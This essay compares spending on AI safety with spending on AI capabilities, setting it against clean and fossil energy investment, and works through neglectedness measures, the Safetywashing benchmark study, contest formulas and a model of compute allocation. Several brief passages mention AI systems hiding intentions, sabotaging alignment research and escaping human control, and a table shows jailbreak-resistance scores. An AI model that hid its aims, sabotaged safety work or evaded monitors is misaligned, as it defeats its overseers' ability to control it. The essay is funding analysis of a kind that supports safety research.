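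Nobody seems to have published a full defence of the ratio as a measure of neglectedness. Hilton's profile for 80,000 Hours listed capabilities spending under neglectedness without explaining what it added. *Everything is neglected* divides claims of neglect into comparisons with what a cause should receive and comparisons with other causes, and has no category for comparisons with what drives the problem. Lee comes closest to a full defence, although the letter makes a different comparison.

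### The AI Belief-Consistency Letter

The letter asks governments to make their alignment budgets consistent with their military budgets. It compares about $800 billion of US military spending with $100 million for AI safety, and argues that accepting this 8,000-fold gap means believing AI is 8,000 times less risky than military threats. If military threats carry the equivalent of an 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the gap implies a 0.001% chance from AI. Median estimates in the surveys Lee cites range from about 2% among expert forecasters to 12% among AI experts.

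Lee adds that a government can't hold the 0.001% estimate if it thinks there is even a 0.05% chance it will later discover that the experts are right. A 0.05% chance that the risk is 2% already contributes 0.001% to the estimate.

The $100 million is a low estimate of safety funding worldwide. Lee puts the budget of the US AI Safety Institute at $10 million, so a comparison within the US government alone would give an 80,000-fold gap. Safety funding has also grown since. With $1 billion for alignment and control, the gap between world safety spending and the US military budget is 800-fold, and the matching estimate of AI risk is 0.01%, still far below the survey medians.

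Military spending doesn't drive AI risk, so the main comparison is between two remedies for two different dangers. This comparison is closer to the absolute measure combined with importance than to the ratio measure. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* makes the related argument that countries' existing actions already commit them to spending more on AI safety, even if they ignore people in distant countries or future generations.

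Lee's supporting notes describe a thousandfold gap between safety and capabilities spending. The notes put alignment funding at $100–200 million and capabilities funding at $200–600 billion or more, which gives ratios from 1:1,000 to 1:6,000, so a thousandfold is the low end. Lee uses the gap to answer people who fear that a public campaign for safety would also attract money to capabilities. At today's figures, adding $1 billion to each side would double safety spending and raise capital spending by 0.14%, improving the ratio from 1:730 to about 1:366. But safety spending would double because it is small, which the absolute measure already shows.

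### Clean energy and AI safety on this measure

Clean energy receives $1.80 of investment for every $1 invested in fossil fuels, while AI safety receives $1 for every $730 spent on AI capabilities. Clean energy leads only in new investment, since the world still runs largely on fossil fuel equipment built in earlier years. To match clean energy's ratio, AI safety would need about $1.3 trillion a year, which is slightly more than the world invests in fossil fuels.

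The choice of measure hardly affects the comparison. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where a tenfold difference equals two points, AI safety would score 6.2 points above clean energy by the ratio measure and 6.7 by the absolute measure. Using Anthropic's research compute ratio of 1 to 16 would shrink the gap to about three points, but that ratio covers one company, while the clean energy figure covers the world's energy system.

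### Urgency without a use for money

A terrible ratio can show that a problem is urgent without showing that money would help. One commenter on Lee's letter asked what the extra money would buy. Armies can buy more of their existing equipment and pay for research to improve it, but the commenter wasn't sure how anyone buys AI safety. Another replied that governments can spend less on AI risk without considering it a smaller risk, as long as they think military spending does more for their goals.

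Amodei gives a reason to take the objection seriously. In 2023, when safety funding was around $125 million and the ratio was probably worse than it is now, people were calling for AI companies to slow down. Amodei thinks this made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models give researchers far more to study. If that is right, extra time, and perhaps extra money, became more useful as the ratio improved, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the ratio.

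Lee replies with an analogy. If a country's enemies built drone swarms that defeated every known defence, the country would keep paying for research instead of cutting its military budget. If there is an even chance that AI safety spending reduces risk as effectively as military spending, and an even chance that it achieves nothing, its expected benefit is half that of military spending. That difference is far too small to justify an 8,000-fold difference in budgets. This is a good answer to someone who thinks uncertainty is a reason to spend almost nothing. However, the even chance is only an assumption, and the reply doesn't depend on how much companies spend on data centres.

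A better reply is evidence that researchers can use the money. The British government's Alignment Project has chosen its first 60 grant recipients and raised £27 million in total, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the funder often encourages grantees to consider larger budgets for compute and salaries. Bengio and colleagues argued that more research may reduce the risks because so few people had worked on many of the problems, though they didn't know whether technical work could solve them in time.

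Funders also see limits to what money can do. Coefficient Giving doesn't think every organisation should grow, and Resolution will receive $52 million of its $160 million only if it meets conditions on hiring and compute needs. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to take on critical safety problems "that no one owns". More money may achieve little on those problems until someone capable of leading the work comes forward.

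## Whether the two kinds of spending work against each other

Dividing spending to solve a problem by spending that adds to it makes most sense if each side reduces the other or undoes its effects. Clean energy fits fairly well, because a solar farm can replace a coal plant. AI safety fits less well, because nobody buys a safety method instead of an AI model, and most safety methods are useful only when applied to a model.

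Two goods are substitutes if people buy less of one when the other gets cheaper, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with petrol and cars. Clean and fossil energy are partly substitutes, while AI safety and capabilities can be complements.

One more dollar spent on a problem changes the total harm by

−b + g × h

where b is the harm the dollar prevents directly, g is the resulting change in spending that drives the problem, and h is the harm done by each dollar of that spending. For a solar farm, b is close to zero. Solar panels don't remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they help the climate only by making g negative. Safety research can have a large b even if g is zero, for example when researchers fix a flaw in a model that a company would have released anyway.

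If safety research makes AI easier to sell and attracts more investment, g is positive. Suppose $1 million of safety research prevents 10 units of harm but draws another $2 million into capabilities. The research still prevents 8 units overall if each extra million causes one unit of harm, but none if each causes five.

### When clean power replaces fossil power

Grid operators usually run the plants with the lowest running costs first. Solar and wind farms have no fuel costs, so they displace whichever plant costs most to run at that hour, often one burning coal or gas. A solar farm that generates 2 terawatt-hours a year prevents about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions if it displaces coal power, but only about 0.8 million if it displaces gas. At midday in a region that already has more solar power than it can use, extra panels prevent no emissions unless batteries store the power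 or lines carry it elsewhere.

Clean power can displace fossil power even while fossil power is growing. If demand grows by 50 terawatt-hours and new clean plants supply 30 of them, coal and gas generation grows by 20 terawatt-hours instead of 50.

The clean plants would have displaced no fossil generation if the new demand existed only because of them, as when a company builds a smelter to use a wind farm's cheap power. Most cases fall between full displacement and none. If people used 10 of the 30 terawatt-hours only because electricity was cheaper, the clean plants displaced the other 20. Some of the displaced fuel may still be burned in other countries, because lower demand in one country makes coal and gas cheaper for the rest.

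Investment figures are a poor measure of how much clean energy displaces fossil fuels. A new solar farm mostly cuts the fuel burned in existing plants, and the IEA's $1.2 trillion of fossil fuel investment doesn't include spending on that fuel. Investment falls only later, if companies cancel mines, wells or power plants. A solar farm affects oil even less directly, because it can't replace petrol until drivers own electric cars.

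### Gas plants, grids and carbon capture

Some energy spending could count as either clean or fossil. A gas plant emits less than half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal plant, although gas leaks from wells and pipelines reduce that advantage. Building one lowers emissions if it replaces a coal plant but raises them if a company builds it instead of a wind farm. A gas plant that runs only when the wind drops can also help a grid take in more wind power. The IEA counts gas plants as fossil in all three cases. Counting the nearly $120 billion for gas plants as clean would raise the 2026 ratio from 1.8:1 to about 2.1:1.

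A power line that carries mostly coal power today may carry mostly wind power in 2040, without further investment in the line. Counting all grid investment as clean therefore depends partly on a forecast of what power the grid will carry.

Carbon capture can add to both clean and fossil investment. The IEA classes a gas plant with carbon capture as clean, but the plant still needs gas, and the wells and pipelines that supply it count as fossil. Oil companies have also long pumped captured carbon dioxide into ageing fields to force out more oil. Carbon capture is the type of clean energy spending closest to AI safety research, because it makes a harmful technology safer and may prolong its use.

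### Why safety and capabilities can be complements

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, defines safety progress as our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. On this definition, safety research is useful when somebody builds a more capable system. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats restraining the development of capabilities as a separate task. Building clean energy supply both provides safer energy and restrains fossil fuel use, whereas funding AI safety research does not restrain capabilities development.

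Safety can even increase demand for AI. Customers will pay more for a model that reliably follows instructions, and a regulator may allow a release because the developer used a good safety method. The method can still be a good investment, but part of its effect may be that more powerful systems are built sooner.

Inside a company, safety and capabilities work compete for researchers and, as in Gan's model, for chips. Grants from outside the company hardly compete with capabilities work. A foundation that pays for a university researcher takes nothing from Amazon's budget for data centres, though it may keep that researcher from joining an AI company.

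Governments could make the two compete more directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests requiring AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Safety research would then replace some capabilities research.

The think tank IFP suggests a more conditional approach, in which governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely.

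### Spending that belongs on both sides

People often argue about which research counts as safety. TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, describes one camp that accuses AI companies of doing capabilities research under the name of alignment, and another that thinks good alignment research inevitably makes models more capable. TW123 suspects that many people in these arguments really want to know whether someone is a good person for doing the work. But calculating a ratio still requires deciding which spending to count as safety and which as capabilities.

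Training from human feedback is the hardest case. People compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and OpenAI then used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which brought a lot of money into AI. Spending on safety and capabilities is still hard to separate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a single stage of training, reinforcement learning, that teaches models to write code and solve science problems as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. If a company spends $100 million on that stage, its invoices don't show how much went toward making the model honest.

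Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is easier to classify. Researchers might use it to detect a model that is hiding its intentions, but it could also help a company design a better model. It is unclear how often it is used that way. Until it is, interpretability mostly counts as safety spending.

Evaluations can also serve both purposes. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network may lead a company to delay the model's release, and engineers can learn from the same results which skills to improve. Larsen and Dean count evaluations as part of a company's internal use of its models, and would divide that use according to whether it significantly advances capabilities. Even serving customers can advance capabilities. In their example, 19% of compute serves customers, and 2 of those 19 percentage points produce material that the company later uses for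 training.

AI systems that do safety research make it even harder to separate safety spending from capabilities spending. Suppose a company pays to train a more capable model, then uses it to look for flaws in other models. The money spent looking for flaws is safety spending, but the spending on training made that work possible, and the same model can also speed up capabilities research.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research on seven factors that affect how much AI could speed them up. Drawing on earlier writers, it treats work with clear goals and quick feedback as the easiest to automate. Evaluations and attacks on a model to find its flaws are therefore easier to automate than working out how AI might cause a disaster or doing interpretability research that depends on insight.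 If capabilities research gives clearer feedback overall, an AI that is better at research could widen the gap between the two fields even if companies used it equally for both. The essay also cites a warning that AI systems with hidden aims could sabotage alignment research in particular.

*Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, advises researchers to consider these side effects and choose work that advances safety more than capabilities. This is sensible advice, but following it requires some way to measure how much the work advances each.

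### The 2024 Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap using test scores. They calculated one capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 general benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the results to separate the models as much as possible, and the resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation among them.

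They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. They counted a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the general benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
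|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31% |
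| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The main results cover 26 safety scores, four of them for image models. Twelve had a correlation with capability above 40%, which fits the study's summary that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Seven had a correlation below −40%, so more capable models tended to do worse on them. The other seven were in between.

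The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject. In a well-calibrated model, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. In chat models, one measure of calibration error had a 20% correlation with accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, had a 95.5% correlation because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present capability improvements as safety progress. A company could do this on the twelve scores closely tied to capabilities by training a larger model and reporting the results. But capabilities spending also increases some of the dangers that safety research is meant to reduce, as the weapons scores show. It would be wrong to treat all capabilities spending as harmful, but worse to count it as safety spending because some scores improve.

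The correlations are unlikely to have arisen only because companies with better models also do more safety training. In models that had not yet had chat training, the correlation was still 70% for TruthfulQA and 64% for MT-Bench, and sycophancy was again worse in more capable models.

The study compared finished models, not budgets, so it does not show that safety spending makes models more capable. It also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. Its models, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are now far behind the frontier, so the correlations may have changed. The study recommended checking them regularly. It noted that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something other than general ability, but by 2024 they mostly tracked it.

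*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) extends the idea of safetywashing to safety cases, which are arguments that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so Westover expects that companies would continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval". If so, money spent on safety cases would count as safety spending while helping companies continue capabilities research.

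### Opposite ways to draw the line

Westover and Sheffield want a definition of "capabilities activities" that governments or companies could use to limit compute. Under this definition, cutting the compute spent on these activities must substantially slow AI progress, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the limit. Reasonable experts must also mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it advances AI.

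The simplest definition to meet all three would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and because they think outside access to models spreads power and information. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but they would consider dropping either one if it proved too hard to judge. They largely ignore activities that use little compute.

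Their preference for counting too much as capabilities rather than too little makes sense for a limit. Suppose a company may use 15% of its compute for capabilities. If an auditor wrongly counts an interpretability experiment towards the limit, the company has to cut back slightly elsewhere, but if the auditor wrongly exempts a large training run, the limit might no longer slow anything. Larsen and Dean are similarly strict, counting any compute that advances capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety.

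The same rule works less well for measuring neglect, because leaving out mixed work makes safety look more neglected than it is. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety also leaves out mixed work, so it has the same bias.

At the other extreme, a commenter in a forum debate about neglectedness suggested that perhaps all of Alphabet's $203 billion in operating expenses in 2022 could count as AI safety spending, because the company is "fairly keen not to end the world". Setting that against the four companies' $730 billion of capital spending in 2026 would give a ratio of about 1 to 3.6 instead of 1 to 730, though the two figures are from different years.

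Another participant objected that only a tiny fraction of Alphabet's staff worked on alignment. The first replied that programmers who never use the word "alignment" still spend their careers trying to make code do what people want. They do, and a strict count of safety grants leaves that work out. But Alphabet would pay for most of this work anyway to sell its products, and much of it makes AI more powerful. If every company that would prefer to avoid a catastrophe could count its whole budget as safety spending, the ratio would be useless as a measure of neglect.

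A better method would divide mixed spending according to its effects. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. In its modelling, it assumes that using 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% on them directly. With 5% already going to capabilities, the safety-to-capabilities ratio would be 5 to 1 before counting this side effect and 2.5 to 1 after. The assumption may be far off, but it is explicit, so others can change it.

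Because regulators would find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, the AI Futures Project would mostly require companies to publish their safety work. A company that used compute reserved for safety to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But the requirement might also lead companies to keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant. The group suggests starting by reserving about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Alternatively, auditors could estimate how much a company would gain by using discoveries from its safety research in its best models.

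Even careful auditing might not produce a precise ratio. Larsen and Dean think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% when companies try to evade the rules. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example.

### Which ratio comes closer to measuring opposed forces

Clean energy and fossil fuel investment are closer to being substitutes than AI safety and capabilities spending are. If investment in clean energy stopped, countries would have to invest much more in fossil fuels to supply the same amount of energy. If AI safety spending stopped, the four big technology companies would probably build almost as many data centres as before. They might build fewer if customers or governments lost confidence in AI, whereas spending on a substitute would rise.

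If companies stopped investing in fossil fuels, demand for clean energy would rise sharply. By contrast, halting work on more powerful AI would make some safety research on future systems less urgent, though researchers could still study today's models.

Capabilities spending can still work against safety. In the race that Lee describes, more money for capabilities can bring dangerous systems before researchers know how to control them. But a safety grant rarely delays those systems, so a rise in the AI ratio could mean better protection against them without slowing their development.

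In energy, the two kinds of spending compete most directly in power generation, where renewable and nuclear plants sell electricity to the same customers as fossil-fuelled plants. The clean-to-fossil ratio there is about 3.7 to 1. In AI, they compete most directly for compute inside a company, where safety and capabilities researchers draw on the same supply of chips. At Anthropic, for example, the split is 1 to 16. The ratio of 1 to 730 is better understood as a measure of how little safety work accompanies the growth of AI.

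## What an extra dollar buys when opposing spending grows

Even when two kinds of spending work against each other, a dollar spent on one side doesn't always become more useful as the other side spends more. Whether it does depends on how the two amounts combine to produce an outcome. Let S be yearly spending to solve a problem, C yearly spending that drives the problem, and V the value of solving it completely. The marginal value of S is how much the outcome improves per extra dollar of S.

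### Four formulas

If progress depends only on the logarithm of S, the outcome is V ln S and the next dollar is worth V/S, regardless of C. This is the 1/R rule behind the absolute measure.

If the outcome depends on the ratio S/C, its value might be written as V ln(S/C) instead. Because ln(S/C) equals ln S − ln C, the slope with respect to S is still V/S. More harmful spending, C, makes the outcome worse by the same amount whether or not a donor gives. On this formula, the effect of the next dollar therefore depends on the absolute level of S, even though the ratio determines how bad the outcome is.

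The third formula treats the two sides as rivals in a lottery where each dollar buys one ticket. The chance of success is S/(S + C), and the next dollar is worth

V × C / (S + C)²

As C grows, this value rises until C equals S and then falls, because its rate of change is proportional to S − C.

In the fourth, the problem is solved if S reaches some multiple k of C, and otherwise nothing is gained. An extra dollar achieves almost nothing until S is near kC.

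The lottery formula comes from contest theory, the study of rivals who spend money to improve their chances of winning. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026), the economist Gordon Tullock introduced it in 1980 and thought it would suit court trials and other two-party conflicts. It became standard in research on lobbying. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives it from general assumptions about how contests work, including that the outcome between any two contestants depends only on their own efforts and not on a third party's.

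Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contest Functions* draws on earlier work about patents to explain how a race can also produce the formula. Suppose each side's chance of finishing in a given month is proportional to its spending. If safety researchers have a 1% chance each month of learning to control a dangerous system and companies have a 3% chance of building it, the researchers finish first about one time in four.

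If progress is steady instead of random, the same race has a threshold. Suppose researchers must spend $20 billion in total before companies spend $2 trillion. They finish in time only if their yearly budget is at least a hundredth of the companies', so k is 1/100. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) describes a similar rule in the Lanchester equations of military combat, where the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

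Economists have used contest models to study AI, but the contest isn't necessarily between safety and capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses one to divide profits between two companies that both raise the risk of disaster by developing more advanced technology. When the risk is high enough relative to the profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival does. Neither company can buy safety research, so the model doesn't show what a dollar of safety spending is worth.

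### Climate and AI in the four formulas

The calculations below are only an illustration. They use the spending figures from earlier sections. In billions of dollars, S = 2,200 and C = 1,200 for climate, and S = 1 and C = 730 for AI. The calculations also give both problems the same V and assume that a dollar is equally effective on either side.

| Outcome | Value of the next dollar, with V = 1 | Effect of doubling C | AI dollar's value relative to climate dollar's |
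|---|---|---|---|
| ln S | 1/S | None | 2,200 times |
| ln(S/C) | 1/S | None | 2,200 times |
| S/(S + C) | C/(S + C)² | Climate up 9%, AI down 50% | about 13 times |
| Success only if S ≥ kC | Almost nothing until S is near kC | Doubles the S required | Depends on k |

In the contest, the next billion dollars would raise the chance of success by about 0.01 percentage points for climate (1,200/3,400²) and 0.14 for AI (730/731²). Doubling opposing spending, C, would make that effect 9% larger for climate (2,400/4,600²) and halve it for AI (1,460/1,461²).

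With a threshold at k = 1, climate spending has already passed the required level and AI safety spending is $729 billion short of it, so an extra dollar is worth almost nothing in either case. If opposing spending (C) doubled, climate would need $2,400 billion and would be $200 billion short. An extra dollar for climate could then matter a great deal, provided others supplied most of that $200 billion.

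The figure of 2,200 also depends on returns falling as fast as the logarithm implies. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 assumed that they fall more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health. Under that assumption, marginal value is inversely proportional to S^0.375. Doubling the budget then cuts the next dollar's value by 23% instead of 50%, and the AI dollar's advantage over the climate dollar shrinks from 2,200 times to about 18. There is no particular reason to think returns in AI safety fall at the same rate as in global health, but the comparison shows how much the choice of curve matters even if C is ignored.

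### Why a worse ratio can make a dollar less useful

If p is the chance of success in the contest, the value of the next dollar can also be written as

V × p(1 − p) / S

The logarithmic formulas put the value of an extra dollar at V/S. In the contest model, the value is V/S multiplied by p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as either side becomes almost certain to win.

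The odds of success are S to C, so doubling S always doubles them. If the odds are even, this raises the chance of success from 50% to 67%. If they are 1 to 730, it raises the chance from 0.14% to 0.27%. More capabilities spending lowers AI safety's odds and further reduces the already small effect of an extra safety dollar. Clean energy is ahead in this illustration, so more fossil fuel investment would bring the contest closer to even and make an extra clean energy dollar slightly more useful.

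Under the contest formula, when S is tiny compared with C, the next dollar is worth roughly V/C. Raising AI safety spending from $1 billion to $2 billion would then lower the value of the next dollar by only 0.3%, whereas the logarithmic formulas imply that it would halve. For a donor who accepts the contest formula, how much others have already given to AI safety therefore matters little, and the growth of data centres matters much more.

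But even in the contest, the value of the next dollar depends on how much each side spends, as well as on the ratio. If both sides double their spending, p stays the same but S doubles, so the next dollar is worth half as much.

In Tullock's formula, extra spending by the leading side always lowers the value of the trailing side's marginal dollar. Sorokin and Matros call this "suppression". They propose a different formula that also allows "empowerment", in which the leader's spending makes the trailing side's money more effective. Their example is a research race with weak patents, where discoveries by the company that spends more leak to its rival. Capabilities spending could empower safety research in a similar way, because better models give safety researchers more to study and can do some of their work. If this effect were strong enough, an extra safety dollar would become more valuable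 as capabilities spending grew, even while safety spending was far behind.

### Whether safety is winning or losing

Taken literally, the contest model implies that AI safety has a 0.14% chance of success. That is much more pessimistic than the expert surveys Lee cites, whose median estimates of catastrophic risk from AI range from about 2% to 12%. The problem comes partly from the formula, under which, as Hirshleifer notes, a side that spends nothing loses everything, however little its opponent spends. For AI, this would make disaster certain without safety spending, though a powerful system might turn out to be safe anyway.

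A more realistic version lets safety and capabilities dollars differ in effectiveness. Jia and colleagues describe contests that give each side's effort a different weight. If one safety dollar counts as much as *a* capabilities dollars, the chance of success is aS/(aS + C). For today's spending to give a 90% chance of success, *a* would have to be about 6,600. A value that high may be plausible because most capital spending goes on buildings and chips, while one good safety method could protect many models.

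The value of the next dollar is still V × p(1 − p)/S. If the chance of success, p, is 90% and the climate numbers stay the same, the AI dollar is worth about 870 times the climate dollar instead of 13 times. Doubling capabilities spending then lowers p to 82% and makes the next safety dollar 65% more valuable. If p started at 25%, doubling capabilities spending would make that dollar about 35% less valuable.

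So in this model, growth in capabilities spending strengthens the case for giving to AI safety if things are more likely than not to go well, and weakens it if they are more likely to go badly. People usually use the safety-to-capabilities ratio in nearly the opposite way, since those who cite it to raise money tend to be more worried.

What an extra dollar buys also depends on how strongly a spending advantage affects the result. Tullock's general formula raises S and C to a power, which Hirshleifer calls m, before comparing them. Luck matters more when m is low, and when m is very high the side that spends more almost always wins. If dollars are again equally effective, the AI dollar is worth about 310 times the climate dollar at m = 0.5. The two are equal at about m = 1.4, and at m = 2 the climate dollar is worth 43 times the AI dollar.

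For any m above 1, returns increase at first. At m = 2, each safety dollar would be worth more than the last until S reached 58% of C, or about $420 billion for AI. *Concave and convex altruism* notes that the appeal of neglected causes comes from diminishing returns, so being neglected would be a disadvantage while returns are increasing.

### When nobody knows the threshold

When a goal requires a known minimum budget, spending far less can achieve little by itself. In early 2020, raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have made little direct difference, because neither sum could pay for delivering doses to billions of people. If AI safety needs a hundredth of capabilities spending, the minimum is $7.3 billion today and will be $10 billion if capital spending reaches $1 trillion. Raising safety spending from $1 billion to $2 billion would then help only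 by attracting more money later or by slowing capabilities spending.

Uncertainty about k changes this. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt recalls an earlier argument that expected returns are often roughly logarithmic when someone works on a single problem of unknown difficulty. The same reasoning applies to an unknown threshold. Suppose k is between 1/10,000 and 1, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. At a ratio of 1 to 730, safety spending has a 28% chance of being high enough. Doubling safety spending raises that chance to 36%, while doubling capabilities spending instead lowers it to 21%.

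Within that range, the chance of success is a constant plus a multiple of ln(S/C), the second formula. The value of the next dollar is therefore proportional to 1/S, whatever C is. At today's spending, an extra $10 million would add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, whether or not C doubles. The logarithmic rule can thus hold even if success is all or nothing, but only for someone who has no idea where the threshold lies. A researcher confident that the threshold is near $7 billion should expect the second billion to add very little to the chance of success and the seventh to add a great deal.

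### Gan's model of a single AI company

Gan replaces these simple formulas with a model of how danger and safety knowledge develop. In the model, an AI company starts by allocating 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts.

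Each month that a dangerous system is in use adds to the risk of catastrophe, and so does each step to a more capable system. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion, so knowledge gained early reduces all the risk that follows.

Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs exposure to danger and makes customers wait for better models. In Gan's main case, moving a unit of compute to safety cuts risk by 25% more if it comes from capability research. If customers could immediately use all the compute freed when that research ends, they would still lose more per unit of risk removed than if the compute were taken from them directly. If they could use none of the freed compute, they would lose less.

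Gan lets customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Using that allowance to raise safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using the same allowance earlier lowers it to 51%. In this version, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. The same approach lowers a starting risk of 25% to 14%.

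In both cases, the approach cuts cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks over time, by just under half. This raises the chance of survival by 24 percentage points in the more dangerous case and 11 in the safer one. The gain is smaller at either extreme of risk. The same proportional cut would lower a 99% risk only to 91%, a gain of 8 points, and Gan finds that a 10% risk falls to about 5%. As in the contest, safety work improves the chance of survival most when the risk is neither very low nor very high.

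Several assumptions drive these results:

- Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. This is one reading of a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, taking compute from capability research would reduce risk by less than taking it from customers.
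- Half of normal safety learning needs no compute of its own, for instance because the company learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
- Danger ends once the company reaches the final level of capability. In one version where it continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on customers' losses leaves the risk above 99%.
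- The model covers one company. It represents rivals only by a rule that no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

How learding depends on compute matters most for choosing between the absolute and ratio measures. In Gan's model, learning depends on safety's share of the company's compute rather than on the number of chips. If total compute doubled while safety kept the same number of chips, an extra chip would add about 29% less learning. The formula ln(S/C) would imply no loss, and the equal-dollar contest would imply a loss of about half. The value of extra safety work therefore depends partly on the ratio in Gan's model, but only because the model assumes that learning depends on safety's share.

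Gan also uses company accounts to suggest where the extra safety compute should come from. In the model, it is better to take it from capability research when that research uses more than 64% of compute, because each percentage point taken then causes less delay. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so capability research alone could still be below 64%.

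### Evidence that would choose among the formulas

For climate, researchers could compare what an extra dollar of clean energy investment achieves in places with different levels of fossil investment. If the emissions avoided per dollar depend only on clean spending, one of the logarithmic formulas fits. If each dollar achieves more as fossil investment rises toward the level of clean investment, and less as it rises past that level, the contest formula fits better. Regional ratios of clean to fossil investment vary enough for this comparison, from about 17 to 1 in the European Union to 0.3 to 1 in the Middle East.

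Separating cause from effect would be difficult. High oil prices can lead companies to drill more wells and households to buy more solar panels in the same year, and sunny countries get more from each panel whatever they spend on gas. Jia and colleagues list this problem, which economists call endogeneity, among the main difficulties in estimating contest formulas. For now, the logarithmic formulas have somewhat better support in energy, because Cotton-Barratt supports them with experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry produces more. A threshold may still apply to particular technologies. If sales of electric cars jump once they cost less than petrol cars, the last subsidies before that point do much more than the first.

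Researchers have fewer chances to observe final outcomes in AI, but they can test parts of each formula. They could apply one safety method to increasingly capable models and record the cost of keeping it equally effective. A constant cost would support counting safety spending alone. If the cost rose in proportion to training compute, safety's share of spending would matter more than its total budget.

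Another test is whether partial success helps. If a monitor that catches half of an AI system's dangerous actions prevents half of the harm, the smooth formulas are reasonable. But if one missed action could let the system escape human control permanently, the situation is closer to a threshold, and donors should pay more attention to whether the field as a whole will ever have enough money.

Gan names four things to measure: the compute used for research, the compute that customers use or leave idle, progress in capabilities, and how much particular safety work reduces the estimated risk. Companies could supply the first three if they kept better records. The fourth is much harder to measure. Counting papers or completed tests isn't enough, because someone has to estimate the chance of catastrophe before and after the work, and experts still disagree widely about the first of those estimates.

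## Whether a higher ratio means progress, and how high is enough

A 2020 post on the EA Forum judged neglect by results instead of spending. It objected that effective altruists treated climate change as well covered because of the effort going into it, even though global emissions were still rising. The writer compared this to refusing to join an army in wartime because it already has plenty of soldiers. One more soldier may make little difference, but somebody still has to win the war. In a related discussion, the writer proposed a test under which climate change would count as neglected until the world starts to flatten its emissions curve.

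This view has advantages. Spending totals include money for projects that fail or would have gone ahead anyway. Measuring emissions also avoids most of the disputes over definitions that moved the 2026 clean-to-fossil ratio between 0.55 to 1 and 3.7 to 1, since a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whether or not power lines count as clean. And some problems get harder to solve the longer people wait. The writer pointed out that ten more years of emissions commit humanity to a warmer climate, whereas ten more years without treating malaria wouldn't commit it to centuries of malaria.

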